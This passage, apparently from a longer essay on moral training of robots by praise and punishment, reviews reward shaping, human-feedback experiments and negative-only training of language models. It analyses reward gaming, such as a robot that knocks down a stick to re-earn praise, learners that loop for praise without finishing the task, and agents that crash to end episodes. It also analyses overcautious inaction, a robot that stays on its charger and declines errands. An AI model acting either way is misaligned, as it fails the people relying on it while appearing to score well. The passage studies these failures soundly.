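Suppose the stick is on the floor, the robot has four possible actions, and it gives each an equal chance of being the one the parent wants. It picks up the stick and receives full praise, *f* = 1. This praise has a likelihood of 0.88 if picking up the stick was correct and 0.12 if it was wrong, so the robot's belief that it was correct rises from 25 to 71 per cent. A second praise raises it to 95 per cent. Silence, *f* = 0, is equally likely in both cases, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

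Praise only changes this robot's beliefs, so the robot gains nothing by earning the same praise again. Abel and colleagues proposed a similar method, in which a robot treats a frown as evidence about a hidden moral standard. Their robot infers how good each act is, but this one infers only which act is correct, so it would have no estimate of how much worse the wrong acts are. That matters when doing the right thing requires giving something up.

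### The robot that knocks down the stick

The robot that maximises its total still loses 1 point per move and earns 10 for the delivery, but it now also earns 5 for picking up the stick, which lies near its starting point. On the short route, leaving the stick is worth 6 points and picking it up is worth 4 + 5 = 9, so the praise has worked so far.

But once the stick is leaning against the wall, the robot can knock it down in 1 move, pick it up again in 2 and collect another 5 points. It loses 3 points for the moves, so each round gains it 2. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its start with a net gain in reward. Without discounting, repeating the loop brings unlimited reward, which is more than the robot gets for finishing the task, so the patient never gets the medicine.

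A deadline would not remove the problem. If the robot has 30 moves, it can spend 2 on picking up the stick, 24 on eight rounds of knocking it down and picking it up, and the last 4 on the delivery. This earns 25 points and delivers the medicine on the last move. Moderate discounting doesn't help either. With γ = 0.9, delivering the medicine from the starting point is worth about 3.9 and playing with the stick forever is worth about 4.9. The praise comes too late to make up for the moves before it only when γ falls below about 0.64.

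One solution is to make the punishment for knocking the stick down larger than 2 points. If the punishment is 3, each round loses 1 point, and the robot does best to pick up the stick once and deliver the medicine. But this prevents only the trick that somebody thought of. A robot that bumps the table until the stick slides off has not knocked it down in the sense the designer meant, so this trick needs its own punishment.

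Another solution is to remove the praise and deduct 5 points if the stick is on the floor at the end of the errand. Leaving the stick then earns the robot 1 point and picking it up earns 4. The difference is 3 points, as it was with praise, but the robot can't gain by making the stick fall, by any method. However, someone has to check the floor, and the robot may lose points for a stick that its owner dropped a moment earlier. The robot also learns of its mistake only after the errand is over. If the designer keeps the praise as well as the deduction, the robot can again gain points by repeatedly making the stick fall and picking it up.

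A robot that treats praise as information has no total reward to maximise, so it has no reason to earn the same praise twice. The Bayesian robot may still knock over a standing stick out of ignorance, because at first it has no evidence about what to do with one. One full punishment for knocking it down would cut the robot's belief that this is the right thing to do from 25 to 4 per cent. The approach also depends on a correct assumption about what the parent means. A parent who says "good" just to be encouraging would teach the robot the wrong lesson.

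| Cure | Gain from one round | Leave the stick | Pick it up once | What the cure requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 6 | 9 | – |
| Punish knocking by 3 | −1 | 6 | 9 | Foreseeing every way to make the stick fall |
| Charge 5 at the end, without praise | −3 | 1 | 4 | A definite end and a check of the floor |
| Read praise as information | No total to increase | – | – | A correct assumption about what the trainer means |

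Smaller praise would also work if it were worth between 2 and 3 points. More than 2 points outweighs what the robot loses by picking up the stick, and less than 3 doesn't make up for what it loses over a whole round. A designer who knows how many points the robot loses with each move could choose 2.5, but a parent saying "good" in the hallway can't be expected to choose a value in such a narrow range.

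TAMER also avoids the cycle because it compares only the predicted feedback for the next move, so praise for picking up the stick cannot make knocking it down attractive. However, the parent must teach every move, including the first of the two moves needed to pick up the stick and each step towards the patient.

### Why harmless shaping cannot teach a preference

Engineers had already seen such cycles in reward shaping, a common technique that adds rewards or punishments to an existing reward to guide learning. Klassen (2016) describes a well-known failure in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm gave a learner extra reward for steering a simulated bicycle towards its destination, and it rode in circles.

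Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, Φ(*s*). A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the extra reward

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The theorem says that extra rewards of this form never change which policies are best. With γ = 1 it is easy to see why. Over a whole trip the extra rewards add up to

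[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The potentials in between cancel out, so a loop that returns to its starting point adds nothing. Every route from start to end receives the same extra reward, so the ranking of the routes stays the same. The potentials still cancel with discounting because the formula includes γ. Ng and colleagues also prove that an extra reward of any other form can change the best policy in some tasks.

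Praise that follows the theorem stops the medicine robot from gaining points by repeatedly picking up the stick and knocking it down, but it doesn't make the robot finish with the stick up. Suppose the potential is 5 when the stick is up and 0 when it is on the floor. With γ = 1, the robot gains 5 points for picking up the stick and loses 5 for knocking it down, so doing both leaves it 3 points down for the moves. But the theorem treats the end of the errand as a single final state with a single potential, say 0, so a robot that finishes with the stick up loses 5 points on its last move. Picking up the stick is then worth 4 + 5 − 5 = 4 and leaving it is worth 6, so the robot leaves it on the floor, as it did before anyone praised it.

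The designer could cancel the final repayment. The robot would then keep its 5 points and pick up the stick, but the extra reward would no longer have the form the theorem requires. It would amount to 5 points of praise and a 5-point punishment for knocking.

Moral training is needed because the best policy under the task reward is not the one people want. Potential-based shaping can't fix this, since it guarantees that the best policy stays the same. To teach a new preference, the designer must use a reward without that guarantee and find another way to check for cycles that the learner could repeat to collect extra reward.

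Protected shaping can still help a robot learn faster once its rewards express the right preference. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner receiving such shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with estimates based on the potential. Shaping therefore acts like an initial guess, and experience then corrects any errors in it. If the medicine robot's estimates start higher near the patient, it will probably find the patient sooner.

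### How people use praise

Positive reward cycles would matter little if trainers avoided them. Ho and colleagues used a virtual garden of nine tiles to test whether trainers do. A dog had to walk two tiles up and two to the right, from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right, without stepping on the four flowerbed tiles at the bottom right.

In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online trained a "school" of 24 dogs, and the analysis included 39 of these people. Each dog took one step, and together the dogs covered every possible step. The participants responded on a sliding scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. They also judged which combinations of feedback a dog would welcome. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to no feedback.

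By this standard, 36 of the 39 "knowingly" produced at least one positive reward cycle, meaning that their own answers implied a net gain for the dog, whether or not they noticed the loop. In one such loop, the dog walks up the path, turns into the flowerbeds and comes back to where it started. Four of its six steps deserve praise when judged separately. On a scale where treats count as 1 and a shock as −1, the whole loop earned an average of 1.20.

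The feedback fell into two main styles. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the Bayesian learner assumes. Another sixteen judged only the tile the dog walked onto, praising it for any part of the path, even when it was heading away from the house, and punishing it for the flowerbeds. The other eight fell into smaller groups. Eleven of the sixteen had mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the second style.

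A parent with the second style would praise the medicine robot for staying in the permitted part of the hall, whichever way it was going. A reward maximiser could then collect praise by going back and forth. A robot that uses a reward model or Bayesian inference would also have no reason to go forwards rather than backwards if it received equal praise for both from the same spot.

The mixed scale could have confused people, because shocks and treats may seem like incentives while scolding and praise may seem like messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could use only physical feedback, such as a tap or a biscuit, and half could use only words. Cycles appeared in the responses of 36 of the 40 people who used physical feedback and 35 of the 40 who used words.

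People might also start out generous and withdraw their praise as the learner improves. To test this, the researchers showed participants a single dog whose improvement was scripted. When the dog walked the six-step loop after two perfect days, the 37 people in the analysis still gave it an average total of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days, the average total was 0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero, although praise for individual correct steps remained clearly positive.

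So trainers do reduce their praise, and given enough time this particular loop stops being rewarding. This gives some support to the idea that people eventually teach with incentives. However, the scripted dog behaved perfectly for a week regardless of its feedback. A robot that actually maximised reward could have found the loop while it was still rewarding, so the reduction in praise could come too late.

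### When the learner responds

In Experiment 3a, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned. Each person worked with one of six learning programs for ten simulated days, and each day ended when the dog reached the house or after ten steps. The dogs took a random step a fifth of the time. Four of the programs maximised feedback. They differed in whether they planned ahead with a map of the garden or learned purely by trial and error, and in whether they started with high estimates of the feedback for untried steps.

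The other two programs used Bayesian inference. One started by giving equal probability to all 2,592 possible policies (two choices on each of three tiles, three on each of four tiles and four on the middle one, or 2³ × 3⁴ × 4). The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if every tile had a fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1. That assumption slowed it down at first, because it interpreted praise on the path as meaning that the path tiles were valuable in themselves.

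People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, with no detectable difference between them. But only the two that treated feedback as information could be taught the whole task, which included going into the house. The reward-maximising learners stayed outside and collected praise on the path.

In simulations, all the maximisers learned the task from an artificial trainer that gave a large reward for entering the house by the path and moderate punishments for stepping into the garden or walking backwards. Their failure with human trainers therefore came from a mismatch between how they learned and how people gave feedback. Programs that were better at maximising tended to do worse at the task. Those that planned with a map completed it less often than those that learned by trial and error, but received slightly more praise for the intermediate steps.

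Trainers didn't cut back this praise when a dog was exploiting it. Ho and colleagues found the same broad pattern with another 180 people and dogs that never stepped at random. They found it again with 180 people who trained a virtual four-year-old to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

They also prove that a fixed pattern of feedback containing a positive reward cycle cannot teach a reward maximiser the target policy. The proof adds little, because they count a loop as a positive reward cycle only if it yields more reward than the target policy, and a maximiser by definition chooses whatever yields more. The argument therefore rests mainly on the experiments, which have limits. No participant believed they were training a robot, and the learners had no reward except the feedback. A home robot that loses a point for every move would ignore many small cycles that trapped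 the dogs.

The distinction between feedback as incentive and feedback as message is also less sharp than the experiments suggest. Ho and colleagues note that praise probably signals "correct" partly because it is pleasant, and that people may mix the two uses in other settings. Still, a designer who relies on ordinary people to train a maximiser would be counting on them to teach differently from the more than 500 participants in the interactive experiments.

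### Short-sighted learners and tasks without an end

Knox and Stone found the same problem when they studied how far ahead a learner should look when its reward comes from a person. They began with evidence that trainers favour praise. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than punishment during the first quarter of training, when the learner was usually at its worst, and 69.8 per cent of all feedback was positive. Of the 46 people Knox and Stone looked at, who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more praise than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Even trainers whose agents played Tetris very badly gave mostly positive feedback.

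A bias towards praise makes cycles likely. Knox and Stone took reward models learned from 19 of the car trainers and had a new learner maximise the predicted feedback with different discount factors (γ). All 19 models led to the worst possible driving with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. The learner collected more predicted praise as its driving got worse.

But these people had originally trained a short-sighted learner, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which people taught a simulated robot to reach water in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Different trainers worked with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, and success fell as the discount factor rose. Feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained a cycle that would trap a learner that did not discount future reward.

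In this experiment, unlike in the garden, the balance of praise and punishment changed with the learner. Most people who trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key worked. The two findings may be compatible, because Ho and colleagues measured praise for correct steps, while Knox and Stone measured the overall balance. A robot that wanders in circles makes more mistakes for its trainer to punish, even if the trainer's standards never change.

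Another solution, besides making the learner short-sighted, is to let the task continue after the robot succeeds. If the task ends when the robot reaches the water, the praise ends too, which in effect penalises the robot for succeeding. Knox and Stone changed the maze so that reaching the water sent the robot back to the start and the feedback continued. In their analysis of 107 trainers, success was then about equally common at every discount factor below 1, and highest at 0.99. They describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted learner by human reward.

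The same change would stop the medicine robot from playing with the stick. Suppose the robot begins another errand from the same starting point immediately after each delivery, and the stick stays up unless the robot knocks it down. A delivery on the short route earns 6 points in 4 moves, or 1.5 per move, while a round with the stick earns 2 points in 3 moves, or about 0.67 per move. A robot that looks far enough ahead will therefore keep making deliveries.

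However, time is now more valuable to the robot. Picking up the stick earns 5 − 2 = 3 points in two moves, the same as the robot would earn by spending those moves on deliveries, so praise of 5 no longer gives it a reason to pick up the stick. The praise must be above 5 to make picking up the stick worthwhile, and below 7.5 to keep the robot from knocking it down again. This range is wider than the 2 to 3 for a single errand, but the trainer can still miss it.

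When far-sighted learning works, the robot copes better with unfamiliar situations. Knox and Stone took robots that had learned to reach the water reliably and started them from each of ten cells off the best route. Of the 19 robots trained with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. When the best route was blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 robots trained with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9. The far-sighted robots had evidently learned something about the goal as well as the moves that led to it. A medicine robot trained this way would have a better chance of reaching the patient after someone moved the furniture.

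The success depended on the maze being small enough for the program to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times during each move. When Knox and Stone limited the planning to routes starting from the robot's current position, as larger problems usually require, the median number of moves before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250. Praise had made the places the robot had already visited look attractive, so it stayed near them. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications and left far-sighted learning as a topic for research.

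Because a TAMER learner is short-sighted, the trainer has to supply all the foresight in moral training. If the robot leaves a gate open and a child wanders through it ten minutes later, the learner can't trace the harm back to the gate. It will learn to close gates only if someone sees the danger in time and objects to the open gate itself.

### What remains when the praise stops

A robot's owners will eventually stop praising it. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact to argue that feedback from other people works best as information. In its example, a toddler named Maria is trying to open a box. Her mother encourages her and then leaves, and Maria keeps trying until she succeeds. If Maria had been working for the encouragement, she should have lost interest once it stopped, just as an animal stops visiting a place where it no longer finds honey.

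They distinguish between reward, which is a feature of an experience, and value, which is a prediction of the rewards an action will lead to. Honey is a reward, and opening the jar has value because it leads to honey. On their account, the mother's encouragement conveys that trying has value. A learner that treats her encouragement as a reward, like the honey, has mistaken a message about how to get a reward for the reward itself.

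Suppose a punishment has closed the cycle, and the medicine robot has learned by Q-learning that picking up the stick is worth 9 and leaving it is worth 6. Then the parent stops praising it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for the first move towards the stick stays at 9 after the first unpraised errand, then falls to 7.75, 6.5 and 5.56, so the robot leaves the stick on the fifth errand. A Bayesian robot with the likelihoods given above would keep picking it up, because silence gives it no new information. The original TAMER learner would also keep the habit, because it doesn't update its model when it gets no feedback.

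A drawback of persistence is that mistaken lessons also last. If the parent praised the robot once by accident and then left, the Bayesian robot would keep acting on that praise, while a maximiser that still received its task reward would gradually return to the behaviour that reward favoured.

Dargasz's 2025 learner treats a judgement as information, as some other methods do, but it learns from a correction a moral reason that can apply to later cases, not just a single correct action. The language models that Tennant and colleagues trained in the same year maximised reward. A formula calculated their rewards from the moves of a game, so they avoided the mismatch that made the virtual dogs fail. A player who keeps cooperating in a repeated game to collect another bonus is also doing what the designer wanted, whereas picking up a walking stick is worth doing only if the learner didn't make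 it fall to earn another reward.

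## Choosing the mix of praise, punishment and silence

A trainer watching the medicine robot can praise an action, punish it or say nothing. How much the robot learns from each response depends on how many of its options were acceptable.

### What each sign can teach

Information theory measures a message by how far it narrows the possibilities. A message that reduces *N* equally likely possibilities to *n* carries log₂(*N*/*n*) bits, so one bit halves them. Suppose the robot has four possible actions, exactly one is right, and the trainer praises that one and punishes the others. Praise leaves one candidate out of four, which is 2 bits. Punishment leaves three, which is log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. If exactly one action is forbidden and the trainer praises the other three, the figures reverse. Punishment identifies the forbidden action and carries 2 bits, while praise only shows that one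 action is allowed and carries about 0.4.

A robot choosing at random gets the informative response only one time in four, so the average in both cases is about 0.8 bits per response, which is within Turing's limit for a yes-or-no signal. A trainer who leads the robot to the stick and then praises it for picking it up doesn't have to wait for the robot to do so by chance.

Duties to help tend to resemble the case with one right action. When someone drops a walking stick, for example, few of the things a robot could do would help them. Duties not to harm tend to resemble the case with one forbidden action, since a robot can cross a hall in many acceptable ways and only a few would run over a child's hand. This is a reason to teach robots to help mainly through praise, and to avoid harm mainly through punishment.

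Both duties apply if the stick has fallen on the carpet where the child is playing. The robot can drive onto the carpet to fetch it, ask a parent to pick it up, carry on with the delivery or wait. Asking is best, driving onto the carpet is forbidden, and the other two are harmless but unhelpful. Punishing the robot for driving onto the carpet protects the child but leaves the robot free to ignore the stick. Praising it for asking teaches the robot what to do when a parent is there. Without a parent, it has to choose among the other three actions, and the praise hasn't taught it which one is dangerous.

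So the trainer needs both praise and punishment here, and silence becomes useful too. There are 4 × 3 = 12 possible combinations of a best action and a forbidden one. If the trainer praises the best action, punishes the forbidden one and ignores the rest, praise or punishment leaves three possible combinations, and silence leaves six. The robot then gets an average of 1.5 bits from each response, almost twice as much as before, but only if it knows that silence means "allowed, but not the best".

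### When silence means something

The Bayesian learner that Ho and colleagues tested learns nothing from silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, point out that this wastes evidence. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, the dog can infer from silence that it behaved correctly.

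Their model describes a trainer's style with two numbers. The trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems correct and μ₋ after one that seems wrong, and misjudges the action with probability ε. The probability of silence is then

*P*(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

*P*(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mostly praises might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one. If the medicine robot initially gives each of four actions a 25 per cent chance of being right, silence lowers that chance to 5 per cent for the action it just took. With a trainer who mostly punishes, the two probabilities swap, and silence raises the chance to 67 per cent.

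Loftin and colleagues built two learners on this model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) requires the trainer's style to be specified in advance, while I-SABL infers it. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in some situations, I-SABL can check whether silence there tends to follow correct or wrong actions, then use the result to interpret silence in situations where it has had less feedback.

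In a study of which training styles people use, volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats. In 125 of 227 sessions they mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, in 93 they usually responded to both, and in only 6 did they mostly punish. But some of these volunteers came from dog-training forums. When paid online workers trained a learner drawn as a robot, they usually responded to both correct and wrong actions in 188 of 213 sessions and mostly relied on reward in 21. The figures for a learner drawn as a dog were not significantly different. Most owners of a home robot will therefore probably respond to both good and bad conduct, while a minority will show disapproval only by withholding praise.

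In the first volunteer study, SABL assumed a balanced trainer and learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two learners that treated feedback as numbers to average. In the second study, which had more experienced dog trainers, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. The table shows the effect of a wrong assumption about the trainer, using simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible target policies. It gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the right policy.

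| Trainer's style | Learner infers the style | Learner assumes a balanced trainer | Learner assumes the correct style | Learner assumes the opposite style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 47 | – |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually fails |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | 51 | Usually fails |

These simulated trainers behaved exactly as the model assumes, which makes the method look better than it would with real trainers. Real trainers leave the room, and they change style (about 15 per cent of sessions in the first volunteer study did not keep to one). Suppose the medicine robot is 95 per cent sure that it should pick up the stick, and has concluded that its trainer mostly praises. If the trainer leaves and the robot counts the silence as disapproval, three unpraised errands cut its confidence to 8 per cent, and it tries something else. A robot that expects punishment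 makes the opposite mistake and takes silence as approval of whatever it does, even when nobody is there. The robot should count silence as evidence only when it has reason to think that someone is watching.

### Punishment that costs nothing

Punishment may not need to hurt if it works as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, tested this idea in four experiments with human participants. Participants expected harmless punishments that conveyed a message to be as effective as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred the harmless ones. They readily looked for the message in a punishment and expected learning to depend on how easy that message was to infer.

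These results mostly concern what people expect punishment to do, which may differ from what it does. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024) measured behaviour instead. In the study, 224 students played 40 rounds of a game in groups of four, each choosing how much to put into a shared fund that benefited everyone. In groups where players could pay to reduce each other's earnings, contributions rose throughout. In groups where they could only send disapproval points, contributions peaked in the seventh round and then declined until they were no higher than in groups with no feedback.

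The two findings can be reconciled. The students knew from the start what the others wanted and had a financial reason not to do it, so after a few rounds they learned nothing new from the disapproval points. Disapproval alone can help a pupil who doesn't know what is wanted, but not a student who knows and is tempted to do otherwise. Which of the two a robot resembles depends on how it learns. For a robot that infers what its trainer wants, a punishment of 0.1 can convey the same information as one of 100, provided the robot knows how to interpret it. A reward maximiser is always in the students' position, so a punishment that subtracts nothing from its reward has no effect on it.

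The meaning of a punishment also depends on who gives it. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes experiments in which what people learned from seeing an authority punish someone depended on their earlier beliefs about the authority and about how wrong the act was. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that paying bystanders to punish made the people they punished contribute less to others, and argue that the payment obscures the punishment's meaning. A company that paid reviewers for each fault they found in a robot's conduct might weaken its feedback in the same way.

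### Where zero lies

A reward maximiser's behaviour depends on the actual reward values, including where zero falls on the scale. Suppose someone adds 2 points to every move the medicine robot makes. An ordinary move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, and the move that completes the delivery earns 11 instead of 9. The differences between moves are unchanged, but the short route is now worth 14 points and the detour 16, and a robot that wanders for 99 moves before delivering earns 110. Because each extra move adds to the total, a robot that doesn't discount future rewards does best by never delivering.

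Discounting prevents the robot from wandering forever only if it is strong enough. Wandering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) points, which exceeds the 11 points for completing the delivery when γ is above about 0.91. With a limit of 30 moves, the robot would wait until the last one to deliver.

It is easy to add the same amount to every reward by mistake. A parent who favours praise may well say "good" after every move to be encouraging. If the software records the word as +2, this adds 2 points to each move. A designer who renumbers ratings of −2 to 2 as 0 to 4 also adds 2 points to each.

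Adding a constant *c* to the reward for every move can change which policy is best when the errand has an end. The total rises by *c* times the number of moves, which favours long errands if *c* is positive and short ones if it is negative. If the robot's work never ended, every policy would gain the same amount and their order would stay the same. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) confirms that a constant shift doesn't change the best policy in this never-ending case, but shows that it still affects exploration. If a learner's estimates start at 0 and all rewards are negative, anything it tries looks worse than the untried alternatives, so it explores more. Positive rewards have the opposite effect.

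Researchers who train agents to imitate demonstrations have run into the problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments in which agents whose learned rewards were always positive ran until the time limit every time without finishing the task. Always-negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways to end it, agents used them, and their episodes were shorter but less often successful.

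A medicine robot could do the same. If it is lost and needs 20 more moves to reach the patient, carrying on scores −20 + 10 = −10. If hitting a wall ends the errand and loses only 5 points, hitting the wall scores better. Something like this may have happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), where a simulated robot arm had to reach a target among pillars and lost points at every step. In preliminary runs in which a collision ended the episode, one version of the learner ended up colliding every time. The paper treats this as a failure to learn, so it is only a plausible guess that the learner collided because crashing lost fewer points.

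*DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for either bias. It puts a learner in a world with three states, where the learner can move back and forth between two of them or go to the third, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A learner that is biased towards stopping does well in the second version and badly in the first, so running both reveals the bias.

Asking people to compare two pieces of conduct, instead of scoring each, doesn't determine the zero point either. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that adding a constant to all the learned rewards leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, so the comparisons can't be used to tell whether ending a task is desirable. One solution is to include what happens after the task ends, with a reward of 0, in the comparisons. The trainer would then judge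 whether a robot standing idle after delivering the medicine is better than one still wandering the hall. TAMER avoids this problem because adding the same number to every prediction doesn't change which action has the highest prediction.

### The robot that stays at home

Heavy punishment can teach a robot to do nothing. Suppose the medicine robot scores 0 points for declining an errand and 4 for completing it by the detour, but even on the detour it bumps into somebody on one trip in fifty. A penalty of 100 points per bump lowers the trip's average value to 2, so going is still better than declining. Any penalty above 200 makes the average negative (at 300 it is −2), and the robot stays on its charger.

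The robot has found the best policy for its rewards. The fault is in the rewards, which score a refusal at 0 even though somebody goes without medicine. If an undelivered dose loses 10 points, the penalty for a bump can rise to 700 before staying put becomes the better policy.

Punishment can also make a learner give up on errands that would become worthwhile with practice. A beginner might bump into people on one trip in five, and with a penalty of 100 points per bump, the average trip is then worth −16 points. The robot learns that errands lose points and stops going, so it never gets the practice that would have raised the value of a trip to 2 points.

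Navigation researchers have tried being more lenient with robots that are still learning. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) argues that treating every collision in training as total failure keeps robots from exploring difficult arrangements of obstacles. Allowing a few collisions before restarting the episode let simulated robots reach a given success rate with less experience. At first, *SEA-Nav* (2026) trains a four-legged robot mainly to reach the goal. As the robot improves, a collision becomes more likely to end the attempt and send it back to about two seconds before the crash to try again. This leniency is easier to defend in a simulator than in a place where the robot could hit a child.

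Counting harms will not reveal a robot that has learned to do nothing, because an inactive robot causes none. *X-NavDP* (2026) checks for inactivity more directly, by penalising a robot that moves less than 0.2 metres in six seconds and ending the episode after twelve seconds of immobility. This would catch a frozen robot but not one that paces up and down the hall, and it would wrongly penalise one that was waiting for a child to get out of the way. A better check for moral training is to run the same errand with and without the child present. A robot that waits only when the child is present has learned caution about children, but one that waits both times has probably just learned to wait.

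### Training on one sign only

The best measurements of what praise and punishment each contribute come from language models. An influential early method was KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). Its main rival, DPO (direct preference optimisation), learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. KTO needs only single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. It computes *r*, the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and assigns the values

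desirable answer: λ_D σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))

undesirable answer: λ_U σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))

σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply it does so, and the two λs let the designer weight good and bad examples differently. The reference point *z*₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall and gives KTO an explicit zero point. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO models matched or outperformed DPO models at every size tested. The method is still in use, for example in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026).

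More recent work removes one of the signs altogether. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on problems with checkable answers. ("Negative reinforcement" here means punishment.) These are its scores on a standard test, in per cent:

| Training signal | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
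|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Punishment for wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

The model learned slightly more from punishment alone than from reward alone, and punishment did not narrow the range of solutions the model could find. This seems to contradict the calculation with four actions, because a mathematics problem has a vast number of wrong answers and ruling out one should teach the model almost nothing.

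The explanation is that the model starts with knowledge from earlier training. When training lowers the probability of a wrong step, the alternatives gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were. In a model that has been trained on a lot of text, the next most likely step is often right. In Zhu and colleagues' words, the method "refines the model's existing knowledge rather than introducing entirely new behaviors".

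Information theory also suggests that a learner gains most from being corrected about actions it thought were probably right. If it gives an action probability *p* of being right, learning that the action is wrong carries −log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information, which is 0.4 bits at *p* = 0.25 and 2.3 bits at *p* = 0.8. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions taught models more than other wrong answers. Training on correct answers alone barely reduced the models' confidence in the plausible wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce convincing mistakes for the learner to learn from.

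For moral feedback, this means that punishment alone might work on a robot whose software has already learned a lot about how people behave. If such a robot gives crossing the play area a probability of 60 per cent and the detour 30, punishing it for crossing will mostly make the detour more likely. A robot that starts from nothing will spread the lost probability evenly over everything else it can do, good or bad. Even with the first kind of robot, if its second choice is worse than its first, punishment will make that worse choice more likely. Entrenched habits are also hard to correct, because the correction in Zhu and colleagues' method is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the probability that the model takes the step. The correction is about 25 times smaller at 99 per cent than at 50. This protects sound knowledge from accidental damage, but it would protect a bad habit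 equally well.

A robotics experiment also shows the need for a starting point. In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to stack objects using recorded attempts, some of which they had labelled good or bad. Imitating all the recordings scored 24, and learning only from the good examples scored 27. Imitation combined with avoiding the bad examples scored 77, and all three together scored 93. The researchers had deliberately made good examples scarce, which exaggerates the difference. They also found that learning from bad examples alone was stable only with a strong penalty for departing from a reference policy. Without that penalty, the learner can keep lowering the probability of bad actions with nothing to keep the rest of its behaviour stable.

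Moral judgements have no answer key, so experiments on open-ended questions are a closer comparison than experiments on mathematics. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions and had another language model judge its reasoning. On one of their two test sets, the judge's score was 0.783 after training on above-average answers alone and 0.544 after training on below-average answers alone. On the other, the scores were closer, at 0.738 and 0.702. Training on below-average answers did better on measures of similarity to a reference answer, where the best mix gave them about five times the weight of above-average ones. The best ratio therefore appears to depend on what is measured, and nobody has yet measured it for moral conduct.

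Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, nevertheless draws a general lesson from results like Zhu and colleagues'. Cheng argues that what people prefer depends on endless details of context, whereas what they reject can be reduced to a finite list of separate, checkable prohibitions. Each prohibition rules out more behaviour, until almost anything left is acceptable.

This is a position paper with no new experiments, and its argument fits factual errors better than moral ones. Whether driving across a carpet is wrong depends on who is sitting on it, and preferences are supposed to be hard to teach because they depend on this kind of context. Prohibitions can also conflict, as Asimov's laws do. Above all, a robot that stays on its charger breaks no prohibition on causing harm, yet it leaves the patient without medicine and the stick on the floor. Cheng concedes that helpfulness may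 be hard to specify in terms of what to avoid, and would keep positive feedback for teaching it.

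## Collecting the judgements: whose, about which cases and in what form

A robot trained by praise and punishment learns the standards of whoever judges it, however well the trainer balances the two. It learns only about the cases its judges see, and only what they can express in their answers. A designer therefore has to choose the judges, the cases and the form of the answers before collecting any feedback.

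### Who judges

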